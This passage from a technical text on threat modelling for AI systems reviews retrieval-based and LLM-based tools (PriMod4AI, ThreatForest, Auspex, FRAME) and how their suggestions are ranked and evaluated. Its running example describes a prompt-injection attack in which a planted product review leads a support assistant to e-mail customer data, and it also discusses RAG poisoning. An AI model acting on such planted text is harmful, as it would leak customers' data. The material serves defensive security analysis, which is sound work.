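A lookup or a logical rule works only after someone has put each attack into fixed fields or exact conditions. But most catalogue entries are prose, which a language model can read directly. With retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a knowledge base for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers. The retailer's assistant answers customers this way, using its manuals and reviews. A threat-modelling tool can do the same with a catalogue of attacks.

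### From a data flow to a suggestion

The process has five steps:

1. The program splits the catalogue into entries, or into smaller passages.
2. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, converts each passage into a vector. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. The program describes a data flow in a sentence or two and converts this query in the same way.
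4. It compares the query with every passage and fetches the k nearest, where k is a number the developer chooses.
5. It puts the flow and the fetched passages into a prompt and asks the language model which attacks apply, and why.

A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity:

```text
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0.

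For the flow from the reviews to the front end, the query might be: "Review text written by the public goes from the reviews store to the front end in live use. The front end puts it into a language model's prompt." *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) names four ATLAS techniques against systems that retrieve documents, and all four would probably be close to this query. Here is a possible result for k = 5, with invented similarity scores:

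| Entry | Similarity | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| RAG Poisoning | 0.71 | Applies: anyone can add text to a store that the assistant reads |
| Retrieval Content Crafting | 0.66 | Applies: an attacker could word a review so that questions about kettles bring it up |
| False RAG Entry Injection | 0.63 | Unclear: it depends on whether the front end marks where each passage begins and ends |
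| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | 0.58 | Applies as preparation: an attacker could find out that the assistant reads reviews |
| Poison Training Data | 0.55 | Does not apply: the retailer does not fine-tune the model on reviews |

The most obvious entry, LLM Prompt Injection, is missing. If it scored 0.54 and came sixth, the program would have fetched it with k = 6, along with more irrelevant entries for other flows. The wording of the query also matters. If the program had built the query only from the fields in the flow's record, such as "review text" and "public", the query would not have mentioned a language model, and the scores could have been quite different.

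The prompt also covers only one flow. The e-mail tool is elsewhere in the description, so the model, like a lookup, can miss the kettle review attack. Including the whole description in the prompt would give the model the facts it needs, but it might still fail to combine them, whereas a logical rule always fires when its conditions hold.

### Two knowledge bases for privacy threats

*PriMod4AI*, a February 2026 workshop paper by Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, applies this process to privacy. Their tool has two knowledge bases. One contains LINDDUN, a privacy counterpart to STRIDE with seven categories: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation, which STRIDE treats as worth protecting, is a threat in LINDDUN because proof of what someone did can harm their privacy. The other knowledge base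 contains privacy attacks on AI models, such as recovering training data. The researchers collected these attacks from about 30 publications dated 2016 to 2025. Each record has a name, a description, a lifecycle stage and a reference.

For each data flow, the program fetches the seven nearest passages from the two knowledge bases combined. Some of the seven may be near-duplicates, which leaves less room for other threats. For example, the AI knowledge base has separate entries for "Data Poisoning Attacks" and "Poisoning Attacks", and two entries on extracting training data that cite the same paper.

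The prompt contains the flow's source, destination, data, sensitivity and lifecycle stage, followed by the seven passages. Its instructions are to report only threats that are logically possible for this flow and to justify each one. If the data is sensitive, the model should normally report at least one LINDDUN threat. This rule may raise recall, but it also biases the model towards reporting a threat, whether or not one exists.

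Savaliya and colleagues ran the tool with two open models, gpt-oss (120 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion), on a face authentication system with eight data flows and a self-driving system with 14. They had no reference threat model from experts, so they compared the results with those of PILLAR, an earlier tool that uses a language model to suggest LINDDUN threats. They ran PILLAR with GPT-4 Turbo, and an analyst removed irrelevant threats from its output before the comparison.

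The comparison uses three measures. Coverage is the average share of the seven categories in which a tool found at least one threat. Recall against PILLAR is the share of the pairs of flow and category reported by PILLAR that PriMod4AI also reported. Overlap is the number of categories both tools reported for a flow, divided by the number that either reported. As a baseline, the table also includes an imaginary program that reports all seven categories for every flow, regardless of the system.

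| System | Tool | Coverage | Recall against PILLAR | Overlap with PILLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face authentication | PILLAR | 71% | – | – |
| | PriMod4AI with gpt-oss | 82% | 85% | 0.64 |
| | PriMod4AI with Llama | 73% | 78% | 0.62 |
| | Every category, every time | 100% | 100% | 0.71 |
| Self-driving | PILLAR | 83% | – | – |
| | PriMod4AI with gpt-oss | 81% | 85% | 0.73 |
| | PriMod4AI with Llama | 71% | 80% | 0.69 |
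| | Every category, every time | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |

The imaginary program does best on every measure, so these scores are not evidence that PriMod4AI selects threats well. PILLAR reports most categories for most flows, and any tool that does the same will agree with it. The higher scores for face authentication are also credited to the wrong model. According to the paper's flow-by-flow results, they belong to Llama.

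PriMod4AI found threats that PILLAR could not, because LINDDUN has no entries for attacks on models. After grouping similar names, the researchers counted 11 kinds of these threats from gpt-oss for the self-driving system and 9 for face authentication. Llama reported 7 and 5, respectively. No expert checked whether the threats applied to these systems.

Savaliya and colleagues measured how often the two models agreed that a threat was present or absent. The models agreed in 78% of cases for face authentication and 72% for self-driving. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.75 and 0.69 respectively. These kappas look too high, because if both figures come from the same cases, kappa can be at most about 0.58 with 78% agreement and about 0.47 with 72%.

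The grouping probably inflated the agreement as well. The program merged two threat names if their word overlap was above 0.20. "Model inversion attack" and "model extraction attack" share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.50, so the program would merge them even though one reveals personal data and the other copies the model.

Even perfect agreement would not prove that the suggestions were right, because both models received the same flow, seven passages and instructions, and they probably learned from much of the same public text. If the search missed an entry, both models could overlook the threat, and this would count as agreement.

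### Searching from a diagram alone

In PriMod4AI the language model decides which threats to suggest, so a bad result could come from either the search or the model. Wäspi (2025) separated the search from the model in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, a master's thesis that adds retrieval to ThreatFinderAI. The only input is a data-flow diagram, and the knowledge base is the OWASP AI Exchange. In the first stage, identification, the program searches for the nearest entries and suggests them directly. In the second, which Wäspi calls validation, a language model explains where each threat arises in the system and ranks the threats by importance.

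Wäspi tried searching once for each component in the diagram and searching once using a text description of the whole system. The thesis also compares several ways of preparing the catalogue: keeping each threat's full text, trimming it by hand, summarising it with a language model, or cutting it into pieces of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that overlap by 100 tokens.

A senior security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist provided the reference threat model. They read about two invented systems, one that predicted patients' future health problems and one that detected anomalies in a banking application. For each system, they chose four threats from a list based on the OWASP guide, and the four they chose most often became the reference.

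| Query | Catalogue text | Health system | Banking system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each component, k = 4 | Full | 3 of 4 found, 3 suggestions | 0 of 4 found, 3 suggestions |
| Each component, k = 25 | Pieces | 4 of 4 found, 5 suggestions | 4 of 4 found, 9 suggestions |
| Whole system, k = 8 (health) or 15 (banking) | Full | 4 of 4 found, 6 suggestions | 1 of 4 found, 6 suggestions |
| Whole system, k = 60 (health) or 30 (banking) | Pieces | 4 of 4 found, 7 suggestions | 4 of 4 found, 7 suggestions |

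There are far fewer suggestions than k because many of the pieces came from the same threat. Precision, the share of suggestions that were in the reference, was 80% for the health system with the second configuration and 57% with the last. Wäspi incorrectly calls this measure the "true positive rate".

Splitting the text into pieces probably helped because a vector for a long entry mixes the description of the attack with countermeasures and background. Wäspi tried different values of k on the same two systems used for scoring, so a new system might need a different value. With full text and k = 4, the method found three of the four threats in one system and none in the other.

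The reference was also very small. The participants named nine threats to the health system, but five of these counted as wrong because only one person had chosen each. If all nine were in the reference, a tool that made five suggestions could achieve at most 56% recall. Because both the participants and the program used the OWASP guide, the test could not reveal threats missing from the guide.

Wäspi also tried a reranker, a second model that scores each fetched passage against the query. It made no difference for the health system and lowered precision for the banking system from 57% to 40%. The highest relevance score was only 0.257 out of 1, perhaps because a query built from a diagram contains too little information.

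For validation, the same four people rated six models' descriptions of one threat to each system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 4.1, and three smaller models, Llama 3.2, Mistral and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, tied at 3.4. The participants liked descriptions that used names from the diagram. The smallest DeepSeek model averaged 2.1, partly because it described a threat irrelevant to the system. In every run, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, wrote in a format that the program could not read.

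These ratings measure how well a model explains a threat that someone else has chosen. Wäspi prompts the model to describe and rank the threats but doesn't ask it to reject those that don't apply, so the second stage doesn't raise precision. All the models are old, and current ones would probably write better explanations and follow the format more reliably.

### Writing the threats before searching

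*ThreatForest*, by researchers at Amazon Web Services, reverses the order. A language model first writes the threats, and the program then searches a catalogue for techniques that match them.

The tool starts from a source code repository. One model examines the files, software dependencies and cloud infrastructure definitions, and summarises the services, data flows and login methods. Another writes threats in a fixed form that covers who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do and what harm follows. For each threat, a third model draws an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it below. An embedding model called ATTACK-BERT then matches each step to the nearest technique in MITRE's ATT&CK. Finally, a language model suggests countermeasures.

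The team can replace ATT&CK with another catalogue, such as CAPEC, without retraining anything, because the catalogue affects only the labels and the countermeasures. If the catalogue has no entry for a threat, the model can still write the threat, but the program may attach the wrong label to it.

Ordinary code checks the output after each stage. For example, a threat must refer to components that the scan found, and a countermeasure must refer to a technique in the results. If a check fails, the model that produced the output generates it again. People can correct the summary of the system, answer questions a model generates about it, and review the threats before the tool draws the trees. Their answers can record facts that the system's code doesn't show, such as the retailer's fine-tuning.

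The researchers tested the tool on seven sample applications, including a chatbot and a travel-booking system. It wrote 12 threats per application, with an average of 240 attack steps. Three instances of a language model scored the results with different priorities, and a fourth could lower their scores but not raise them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the threats scored 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the countermeasures 0.68. Language models have limits as judges, and human experts had not yet confirmed the scores.

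The matching to ATT&CK did much worse, and only 29% of its labels were defensible. In one tree for the chatbot, the step "scan the chat-history table" correctly received the technique "Chat Messages". But another entry, which described only an insider's existing access to the database, received "Serverless Execution". The program discarded matches with a similarity below 0.3, but nearly every step had a match above that. No language model read the candidates before the program chose the nearest one.

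Expert knowledge can also go directly into the prompts, without retrieval. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) did this at JP Morgan Chase in *Auspex*, using the working practices of the bank's threat modellers. A first set of prompts turns a diagram into a description of the system and picks out the components that need attention. The user then chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and prompts for that role produce the threats. The researchers have published only simplified versions of the prompts because the full ones belong to the bank.

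A test of Auspex with GPT-4 Turbo covered eight real banking systems, and each system's own threat modeller reviewed the results. The reviewers rejected 85 of the 246 suggestions as false positives, which gives a precision of 65%. The test did not measure recall. The bank had manual threat models of all eight systems, but these were too inconsistent in form to serve as references.

### With and without retrieval

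Neither PriMod4AI's evaluation nor Wäspi's includes a version without retrieval, so they can't show how much retrieval helped. Wäspi describes an earlier experiment by Elsharef, Zeng and Gu (2024) that compared Llama 2 with and without retrieval. Human raters were satisfied with 75% of the answers when the model had retrieval, and the model did worse without it. But much of the retrieved text was documentation of the system under review, which a model has to be given, whereas it may already know a public catalogue from its training.

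*ThreatForest* compares versions with and without retrieval, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025. In the version without retrieval, the model read the repository and produced the threats, trees, technique labels and countermeasures in a single answer, taking the ATT&CK techniques from memory. The same panel scored both versions.

| Result per application | Full tool with retrieval | Single answer without retrieval |
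|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different techniques | 89 | About 29 |
| Score for threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Score for attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of technique labels that were defensible | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Score for countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The model labelled attack steps more than twice as accurately from memory as with the search, and every technique identifier it recalled was real. However, each version labelled its own attack steps, and the shorter list may have been easier to label. If each step had one label, the search produced about 70 defensible labels per application (0.29 × 240) and labelling from memory produced about 55 (0.63 × 87). A user of the full tool would have had to reject about 170 wrong labels, compared with about 32 from memory. The judges ran on the same model as both versions, so they may have shared its misconceptions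 about ATT&CK.

The result counts against accepting the nearest entry automatically. Neither version let a model read several retrieved entries and choose between them, so the result isn't evidence against that approach. *ThreatForest* took a small step towards it by training a model to judge whether a proposed label was right. The labels this model accepted were right 76% of the time, but it accepted only 39% of the correct labels.

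Newer models can probably reproduce ATT&CK entries from their training at least as well as older models, since ATT&CK is old and widely discussed. ATLAS is younger and changes monthly, so its latest entries may be missing from a model's training data. A fair test would compare a current model's results on the same attack steps with no catalogue, with retrieved entries and with the whole catalogue.

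### Three ways to go wrong

A wrong or missing suggestion can have three causes, and each needs a different repair. To tell them apart, the tool has to record the passages it fetched for each flow.

| Failure | Example in the support assistant | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not retrieve the right entry | LLM Prompt Injection comes sixth when k = 5 | The entry is in the catalogue but was not in the prompt |
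| The model misapplies a retrieved entry | It suggests that the public could plant text in the manuals | The entry was in the prompt, but one of its conditions does not hold |
| The model invents a threat | It warns about attacks through a voice interface | Neither the catalogue nor the system description supports the threat |

A developer can test retrieval without running the language model. If experts have already chosen the right entries for a few flows, a program can count how many of those entries are among the k nearest. Raising k or cutting the text into smaller pieces may help. If the catalogue is small, the simplest fix is to skip the search and put the whole catalogue in the prompt, which Wäspi suggests as a future experiment. The 101 techniques in ATLAS, at around 200 words each, would total about 20,000 words, which many current models can process at once. But Wäspi also cites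 research from 2024 in which models often failed to use information in the middle of long inputs, so an entry in the prompt could still have no effect.

Misapplication is harder to detect because the entry and the threat are both real. In the Auspex study, the reviewers agreed that 16 of the 85 false positives were realistic security threats, but rejected them for the system in question. In a similar example, PriMod4AI reported "Unencrypted Data Transfer" on the grounds that biometric data may leak if nobody encrypts it, but the flow's record has no field for encryption. A tool could require the model to name the field in the description that satisfies each condition, and treat a missing field, like any other unknown, as a question for the team.

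A program can catch some invented threats by checking names. For example, it can reject a threat to a voice interface if the description contains no such component. *ThreatForest* has a check of this kind, but references to technology missing from the scan were still the most common defect in its threats. The check may cover the list of affected components but not the sentences around it. A name check also can't catch an invented attack on a component that does exist.

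### The catalogue in the model's training

A language model may suggest real threats that aren't in any retrieved passage, because its training data describes many attacks. In the example above, a model would probably suggest prompt injection through the reviews even though the search missed the entry. It might also suggest an attack that no catalogue contains. Training can therefore raise recall, and it is why a tool with no catalogue, such as Auspex, can produce useful suggestions.

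However, nobody can inspect this second catalogue. The retailer's team can't look up which attacks it contains, correct an entry or check its date. If the hosting company replaces the model, the suggestions may change even if the first catalogue and the system stay the same. If the team asks the model for a source, it may give one that doesn't exist or doesn't support the threat.

PriMod4AI's prompt tells the model to use its own expertise as well as the retrieved passages, which are "guidance, not a mandatory constraint". The model must give the AI knowledge base as the source of every threat specific to AI, and LINDDUN as the source of the rest. A threat therefore gets the same label whether the model remembered it from training or found it in a retrieved entry. The label records only the type of threat, although Savaliya and colleagues argue that their prompt ties every reported threat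 to a knowledge source.

A more reliable design gives every passage an identifier and asks the model to cite one for each suggestion. The program then checks that the cited passage was in the prompt and marks any suggestion that fails this check as coming from the model alone. The check doesn't prove that the model relied on the passage, or that the passage is sound. In PriMod4AI's knowledge base, for example, the entry on removing critical data cites a paper about a fast face detector for phones. But a reviewer who can open the entry will notice a problem like this. For a suggestion without an entry, the reviewer has to look for evidence elsewhere. If the threat turns out to be real, the team can add an entry for later searches to find.

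## Ranking suggestions by feasibility, success rate and impact

All three linking methods can return more suggestions than a team has time to check; one participant in the ThreatFinderAI study received 1,668 entries. The order of the list then largely determines which threats the team considers. In the earlier example, the tool's 30 suggestions included 18 of the 24 applicable threats. If the team reads ten suggestions in random order, it will find about six applicable threats, a quarter of the total. If the ranking puts applicable threats first, the team will find ten, or 42%.

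### How FRAME scores an attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a program from Ben-Gurion University that gives each attack a risk score from 0 to 10. The score combines how feasible the attack is against a particular system, how often it has worked in published experiments, and how much harm it would do. The user needs to know the system well but doesn't have to be an expert in attacks on machine learning.

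The user first answers 33 multiple-choice questions about one system and one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Eleven cover how severe different kinds of harm would be, and 18 cover conditions that help or hinder an attack, such as how easily the attacker could alter the training data. The last four cover the model's architecture, task, type of data and field of use. The program converts the answers to the first 29 into numbers between 0 and 1. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system. For a model that scores product reviews, for example, a question about manipulating the model's inputs becomes one about submitting reviews.

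A fixed map links each attack to the kinds of harm it causes and to the conditions it depends on, which Shapira and colleagues call feasibility factors. Of the map's 78 attacks, 56 are variants of poisoning that differ in what the attacker knows and can observe. The map doesn't include prompt injection, although the questionnaire lets the user choose "LLM" as the model's task. The retailer could complete the process and receive a ranked list that omits the kettle review attack.

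The success rates come from a dataset of published attacks. The program looks for records that match both the attack and the system. If it finds none, it loosens the criteria step by step and gives the looser matches less weight.

In slightly simplified notation, the formulas for an attack are:

```text
F = product of the scores of the attack's feasibility factors
N = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)
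R = (w1 × B1 + w2 × B2 + ...) / (w1 + w2 + ...)
L = N × R
I = product of (1 − severity) over the attack's impacts
S = 10 × (1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)) × I, at most 10
```

F is the raw feasibility. N is log(F + ε) rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, using its lowest and highest values among all the attacks. The small number ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. R is the estimated success rate, which combines the average rate among the closest matches (B1, with weight w1), the average among looser matches (B2, with weight w2), and so on. L is the likelihood, which the program calculates separately for digital attacks, such as those through a website, and physical ones, such as a sticker in front of a camera. S is the final score.

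Suppose a visitor to the retailer's website tries to recover old support tickets by questioning the assistant. The scores below are invented.

| Feasibility factor | Situation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Digital access to the model's input | Anyone can type a question | 1 |
| Manual design of the model's input features | None | 1 |
| Checks on inputs | Basic | 0.5 |
| Feedback from the model | Text, but no probabilities | 0.5 |
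| Access to data similar to the training data | Fairly easy | 0.8 |

The raw feasibility is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the most feasible attack on the assistant has a value of 0.4 and the least feasible 0.004, and ε is small enough to ignore:

N = (log 0.2 − log 0.004) / (log 0.4 − log 0.004) = 0.85

Suppose that no published experiment matches exactly, that the closest ones had an average success rate of 40%, and that a looser group had 70%. With weights of 2 and 1, R = (2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. The digital likelihood is then 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The physical likelihood is zero, because nobody can attack a text assistant with a physical object. (The program has to treat this as a special case, since the formula for N would divide zero by zero.)

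### A missing "1 −"

The map lists two impacts for this attack, learning general characteristics of the training data and reconstructing the data itself. If the retailer rates their severity at 0.4 and 0.8, the printed formula gives I = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and a score of 0.51.

The printed formula must be a mistake, because it makes the impact decrease with the number and severity of the harms, while the paper states that the impact should increase. Subtracting the product from 1 corrects this and gives I = 0.88 and a score of 3.74.

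| Severity of the two impacts | Score with the printed formula | Score with the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.53 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.51 | 3.74 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 4.25 |

The mistake is in the version that Shapira and colleagues posted on 24 August 2025, but their program probably used the corrected formula. In the published results, the same evasion attack scored 7.48 on two systems and 5.984 on two others. The second score is exactly 80% of the first, which would fit severities of 1 and 0.8. With the printed formula, these scores would mean severities of 0 and 0.2, yet the systems' owners considered evasion one of their most serious risks. Tools built from the paper should use the corrected formula, because the printed one would rank harmless attacks highest.

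A second error exaggerates the benefit of countermeasures. The paper's example is adversarial retraining, which trains the model on attack examples so that it learns to resist them. If the attack's success rate after retraining is 30%, the program multiplies the old score by 0.3, so 5.984 becomes 1.795. But the old score already includes the old success rate, which the new rate should replace. If the old rate was 74.8%, as the published scores suggest, the new score should be 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.748 = 2.4. The attack drops from first to fourth place with either score.

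### Comparing scores between systems

The rescaling step, min-max scaling, gives the most feasible attack on any system a value of 1 and the least feasible a value of 0. Well-protected and badly protected systems therefore both have an attack with N = 1.

Suppose the retailer adds a login page that halves the raw feasibility of every attack. The ticket attack falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the most feasible attack from 0.4 to 0.2 and the least feasible from 0.004 to 0.002. The ticket attack's N is still 0.85, and no attack's score changes, even though every attack is now harder.

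As printed, the formulas multiply the feasibility of every digital attack by the same score, which comes from the answer to the question about digital access. The scaling also cancels out this score, unless it is zero or close to ε. The retailer would therefore get much the same ranking whether its assistant was open to the public or nearly impossible for the attacker to reach.

The value of ε can also affect the scores. If one attack has a raw feasibility of zero, the bottom of the scale becomes log ε. With ε at one millionth, the attack with a feasibility of 0.004 would rise from N = 0 to N = 0.64, although the attack itself had not changed. The paper describes ε only as a small value, so two programs that follow it could rank the same attacks differently.

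A user can still compare attacks on one system. But Shapira and colleagues also suggest that an organisation with several models could score each one separately and merge the results into a single list. With min-max scaling, that list could rank an attack on a well-protected model above a much easier attack on another model. Using the same fixed minimum and maximum for every system would avoid this.

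The number of factors also affects the ranking. Evasion through repeated queries depends on four digital factors, while a backdoor attack through poisoned data depends on ten or more. If every factor scores 0.8, the raw feasibility is 0.41 with four factors and 0.11 with ten. Some of this difference is justified, since an attack with more conditions is harder. But some of the factors overlap, and splitting one condition into two would lower the score without making the attack harder.

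### A dataset of published success rates

To build the dataset, Shapira and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2010 and kept those from selected conferences and journals. They used GPT-4o to extract the type of attack, the model it targeted, the test data and the success rate from each paper's text, tables and figures. If a paper tested several variants of an attack, they recorded each one separately. They used a second prompt to clean up unclear or inconsistent entries.

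The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave each an accuracy score, which averaged 0.8. They don't explain how they scored a record, so this could mean that a fifth of the records were wrong or that most had a minor error. Some errors, such as a wrong publication year, would be harmless, but a wrong success rate would distort the risk score. Because the check covered only records that GPT-4o had produced, it couldn't reveal attacks the model had overlooked. A newer model would probably extract the data more accurately.

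The dataset mostly reflects what researchers like to study.

| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers on computer vision | 56% |
| Papers on cybersecurity | 21% |
| Records of attacks on integrity | More than 80% |
| Records of attacks on availability | 4% |
| Records of white-box attacks | 52% |

Between 2017 and 2021, papers on computer vision outnumbered those on language ten to one. Of the language records, 94% were attacks on integrity, and most of the rest were attacks on privacy. When scoring an attack that slows down a language model, the program would often have to use loose matches, perhaps from image recognition. The final score doesn't show this, but a tool could easily display how many records each success rate came from and how closely they matched.

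This problem seems to have affected the published results, in which the scores 7.48 and 5.984 recur. If evasion was the most feasible attack on all four systems, then N was 1 and the estimated success rate must have been 74.8% each time. One system filters e-mail, one ranks images and two score text. A dataset that took account of these differences would be unlikely to produce the same rate for all four.

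### An evaluation of the top five

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six deployed systems. Developers and researchers who worked closely with each system answered the questionnaire. They then saw the five highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed that these were the most significant risks. Three experts in attacks on machine learning reviewed the same output together and rated its accuracy from 1 to 10.

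| System | Highest-ranked attack | Score | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Detection of malicious e-mail | Evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Backdoor through poisoned data | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | Evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
| Control of a satellite's beams | Evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
| Relevance of products to a search | Evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

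The experts' average rating was 9, and the owners agreed with the ranking in every case. This is good evidence that people who know the systems find the top of the list sensible. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because everyone saw FRAME's ranking before giving an opinion and nobody ranked the attacks independently.

The owners' agreement is also partly circular, because they had told the program which harms they considered most severe and it returned attacks that cause those harms. For example, the owners of the e-mail system worried about privacy because of legal requirements, and two privacy attacks appeared in their top five.

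Two attacks, evasion through repeated queries and evasion with the help of a substitute model, took the first two places for four systems and appeared in the top five for all six. A program that always put these two first, regardless of the questionnaire answers, would have started most of the lists the same way and might have done almost as well. Without a comparison to such a baseline, the ratings don't show how much the 33 questions and the dataset contributed.

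The evaluation also doesn't measure recall. The participants did not make their own list of threats, so they had nothing to compare FRAME's list with. The experts judged whether the output covered integrity, privacy and availability, but one relevant attack in each category would be enough for a "yes". An important threat could be in 40th place, or missing from the map, without affecting the ratings.

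The experts gave the fifth attack listed for the product search system, reconstruction of training data, only 2 out of 10 for relevance. FRAME had also given it a very low score, but the attack still took up one of the five places. A tool that always shows five attacks should therefore also show the scores. The experts also recommended a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system might notice an attacker who sends thousands.

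### Expert judgement and maturity labels

Bitton and colleagues based the severity score for their attack paths on expert opinion rather than published success rates. Eight experts in cybersecurity and attacks on machine learning compared attributes in pairs, which people tend to do more accurately than ranking a long list. For example, they judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor picks up, and by how much. To limit the number of pairs, the researchers arranged the attributes in a hierarchy and asked only about pairs at the same level. They used the answers to calculate a weight for each attribute, and an attack's severity is a weighted average.

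If an expert's answers contradicted each other too much, for instance by rating A above B, B above C and C above A, the researchers asked the expert to revise them. They then measured agreement between the experts with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, and got 0.75. The weights therefore don't depend heavily on any one expert, but the eight experts have similar backgrounds and could have made the same mistake.

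The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs. Access to the deployed model's file was the hardest to obtain. The highest severity scores went to two kinds of black-box evasion and to model extraction through queries, since these require little more than the ability to use the system. Poisoning scored low despite its potential harm, because the attacker needs write access to the training set.

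FRAME's results are similar, with black-box evasion near the top of every list. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Asaf Shabtai worked on both projects and they use similar lists of attacker capabilities.

The low score for poisoning would mislead the retailer, whose customers can poison the training data simply by submitting tickets. FRAME handles this better because its questionnaire asks how easily the attacker could alter the training data. A general severity score is useful for a first ordering, but someone has to adjust it when the system makes an attack unusually easy or hard.

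A third option is to filter by the maturity labels in ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter present this as a way to prioritise emerging or mature threats.

| | FRAME | Expert severity score | ATLAS maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rates | An attack on one system by one kind of attacker | A kind of attack | A technique |
| Main evidence | Owners' answers and published success rates | Comparisons by eight experts | The strongest recorded use of the technique |
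| Result | Score from 0 to 10 | Weighted average | One of three labels |
| Takes account of the system | Yes | Only if someone adjusts it | No |

The maturity filter requires the least work, and anyone can check the incident or experiment behind a label. But it measures the evidence for an attack rather than the risk. If the retailer considered only techniques that attackers had already used, it would ignore a dangerous new attack until someone else had become a victim. The retailer could instead use maturity to order threats with similar impact on its system.

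### Laboratory success and real attacks

A published success rate estimates how often an attack works when tried under the experiment's conditions. FRAME uses this rate as part of a likelihood but doesn't separately estimate how many people will try the attack, even though an attack causes harm only if someone attempts it.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations face little immediate risk from the attacks in research papers. They calculate when it is worth replacing an ordinary model with one that resists attacks but is less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. In 10,000 predictions, it makes 495 errors on normal inputs and 100 on attacks, or 595 in total. A resistant model with an accuracy of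 94.05% on all inputs would also make 595 errors. If all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model is worth using only if it loses less than about one percentage point of accuracy, even before counting its higher training cost.

This calculation assumes a success rate of 100%, so the result depends only on how common and how costly the attacks are. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack can cost far more than an ordinary error, for instance when a fraudster moves loan money to a country that won't help recover it. They also expect more attacks on a fraud detector than on a model that only employees use. The assistant is open to the public and can send customers' data by e-mail, so attackers have access to it and a motive to attack it.

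Raff and colleagues cite little evidence of real attacks. A 2022 survey of poisoning found no real examples, and a 2021 survey of attacks on recommender systems found no practical ones outside research. But both surveys predate the spread of language-model applications. Raff and colleagues also mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. Those users poisoned a live system without any of the optimisation methods in the literature. Real attackers may prefer simple methods that researchers never measured, so success rates for sophisticated attacks could be a poor guide to what attackers will do.

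Real attacks also appear to be a growing problem. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) warned of an increase in attacks and reported that 25 of 28 organisations surveyed lacked the right tools to protect their systems. More recently, according to Cunningham and Dotter, the project behind ATLAS has produced its first rapid report on an emerging AI security incident and a process for producing more. This undermines the view that attacks on AI happen only in the laboratory, but it doesn't establish that the attacks with the highest published success rates are the most likely in practice.

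Even laboratory success rates may not be comparable across papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two jailbreaking success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Papers differ in which harmful requests they test, who or what judges whether an attack succeeded, and how many attempts they allow. The number of attempts alone can change the result greatly. If an attack has a 10% chance of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, so one paper could correctly report 10% and another 99.5% for the same attack.

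The description of FRAME's dataset includes no field for the number of attempts or the method of judging success. An average of records that differ in these ways has no clear meaning. It may still separate attacks that usually work from those that rarely do, but a small difference between two scores should not decide which threat the team examines first.

Estimating losses in money doesn't solve this problem. *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a range of possible losses, much as ThreatFinderAI does. A range conveys uncertainty better than a single score, but the simulation still needs likelihoods as input.

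For the most important threats, a team can measure the success rate on its own system. The ATLAS project has begun writing test scenarios for this, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The retailer could put a malicious kettle review in a test copy of its document store, ask about kettles 100 times and count how often the assistant tries to send out customer data. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 1,000 customers asking about kettles would lead to about 30 leaks, so the threat should stay near the top of the list.

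## How reliable the suggestions are

Ranking determines which suggestions a team reads first, but it can't correct a wrong one or add a threat that the tool missed. Evaluators check the suggestions themselves in five main ways.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an expert list | How far do the tool and the experts find the same threats? | Threats that the experts missed |
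| Expert approval | Do the suggestions look right to someone who knows the field? | Threats that the tool did not suggest |
| Agreement between models | Do two models suggest the same threats? | Whether the shared suggestions are right |
| Repeatability | Does the tool give the same answer twice? | Mistakes that the tool makes every time |
| Scoring by a model judge | Does another language model accept the suggestions? | The judge's own mistakes and, unless it has a list, missing threats |

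### Scoring against an incomplete list

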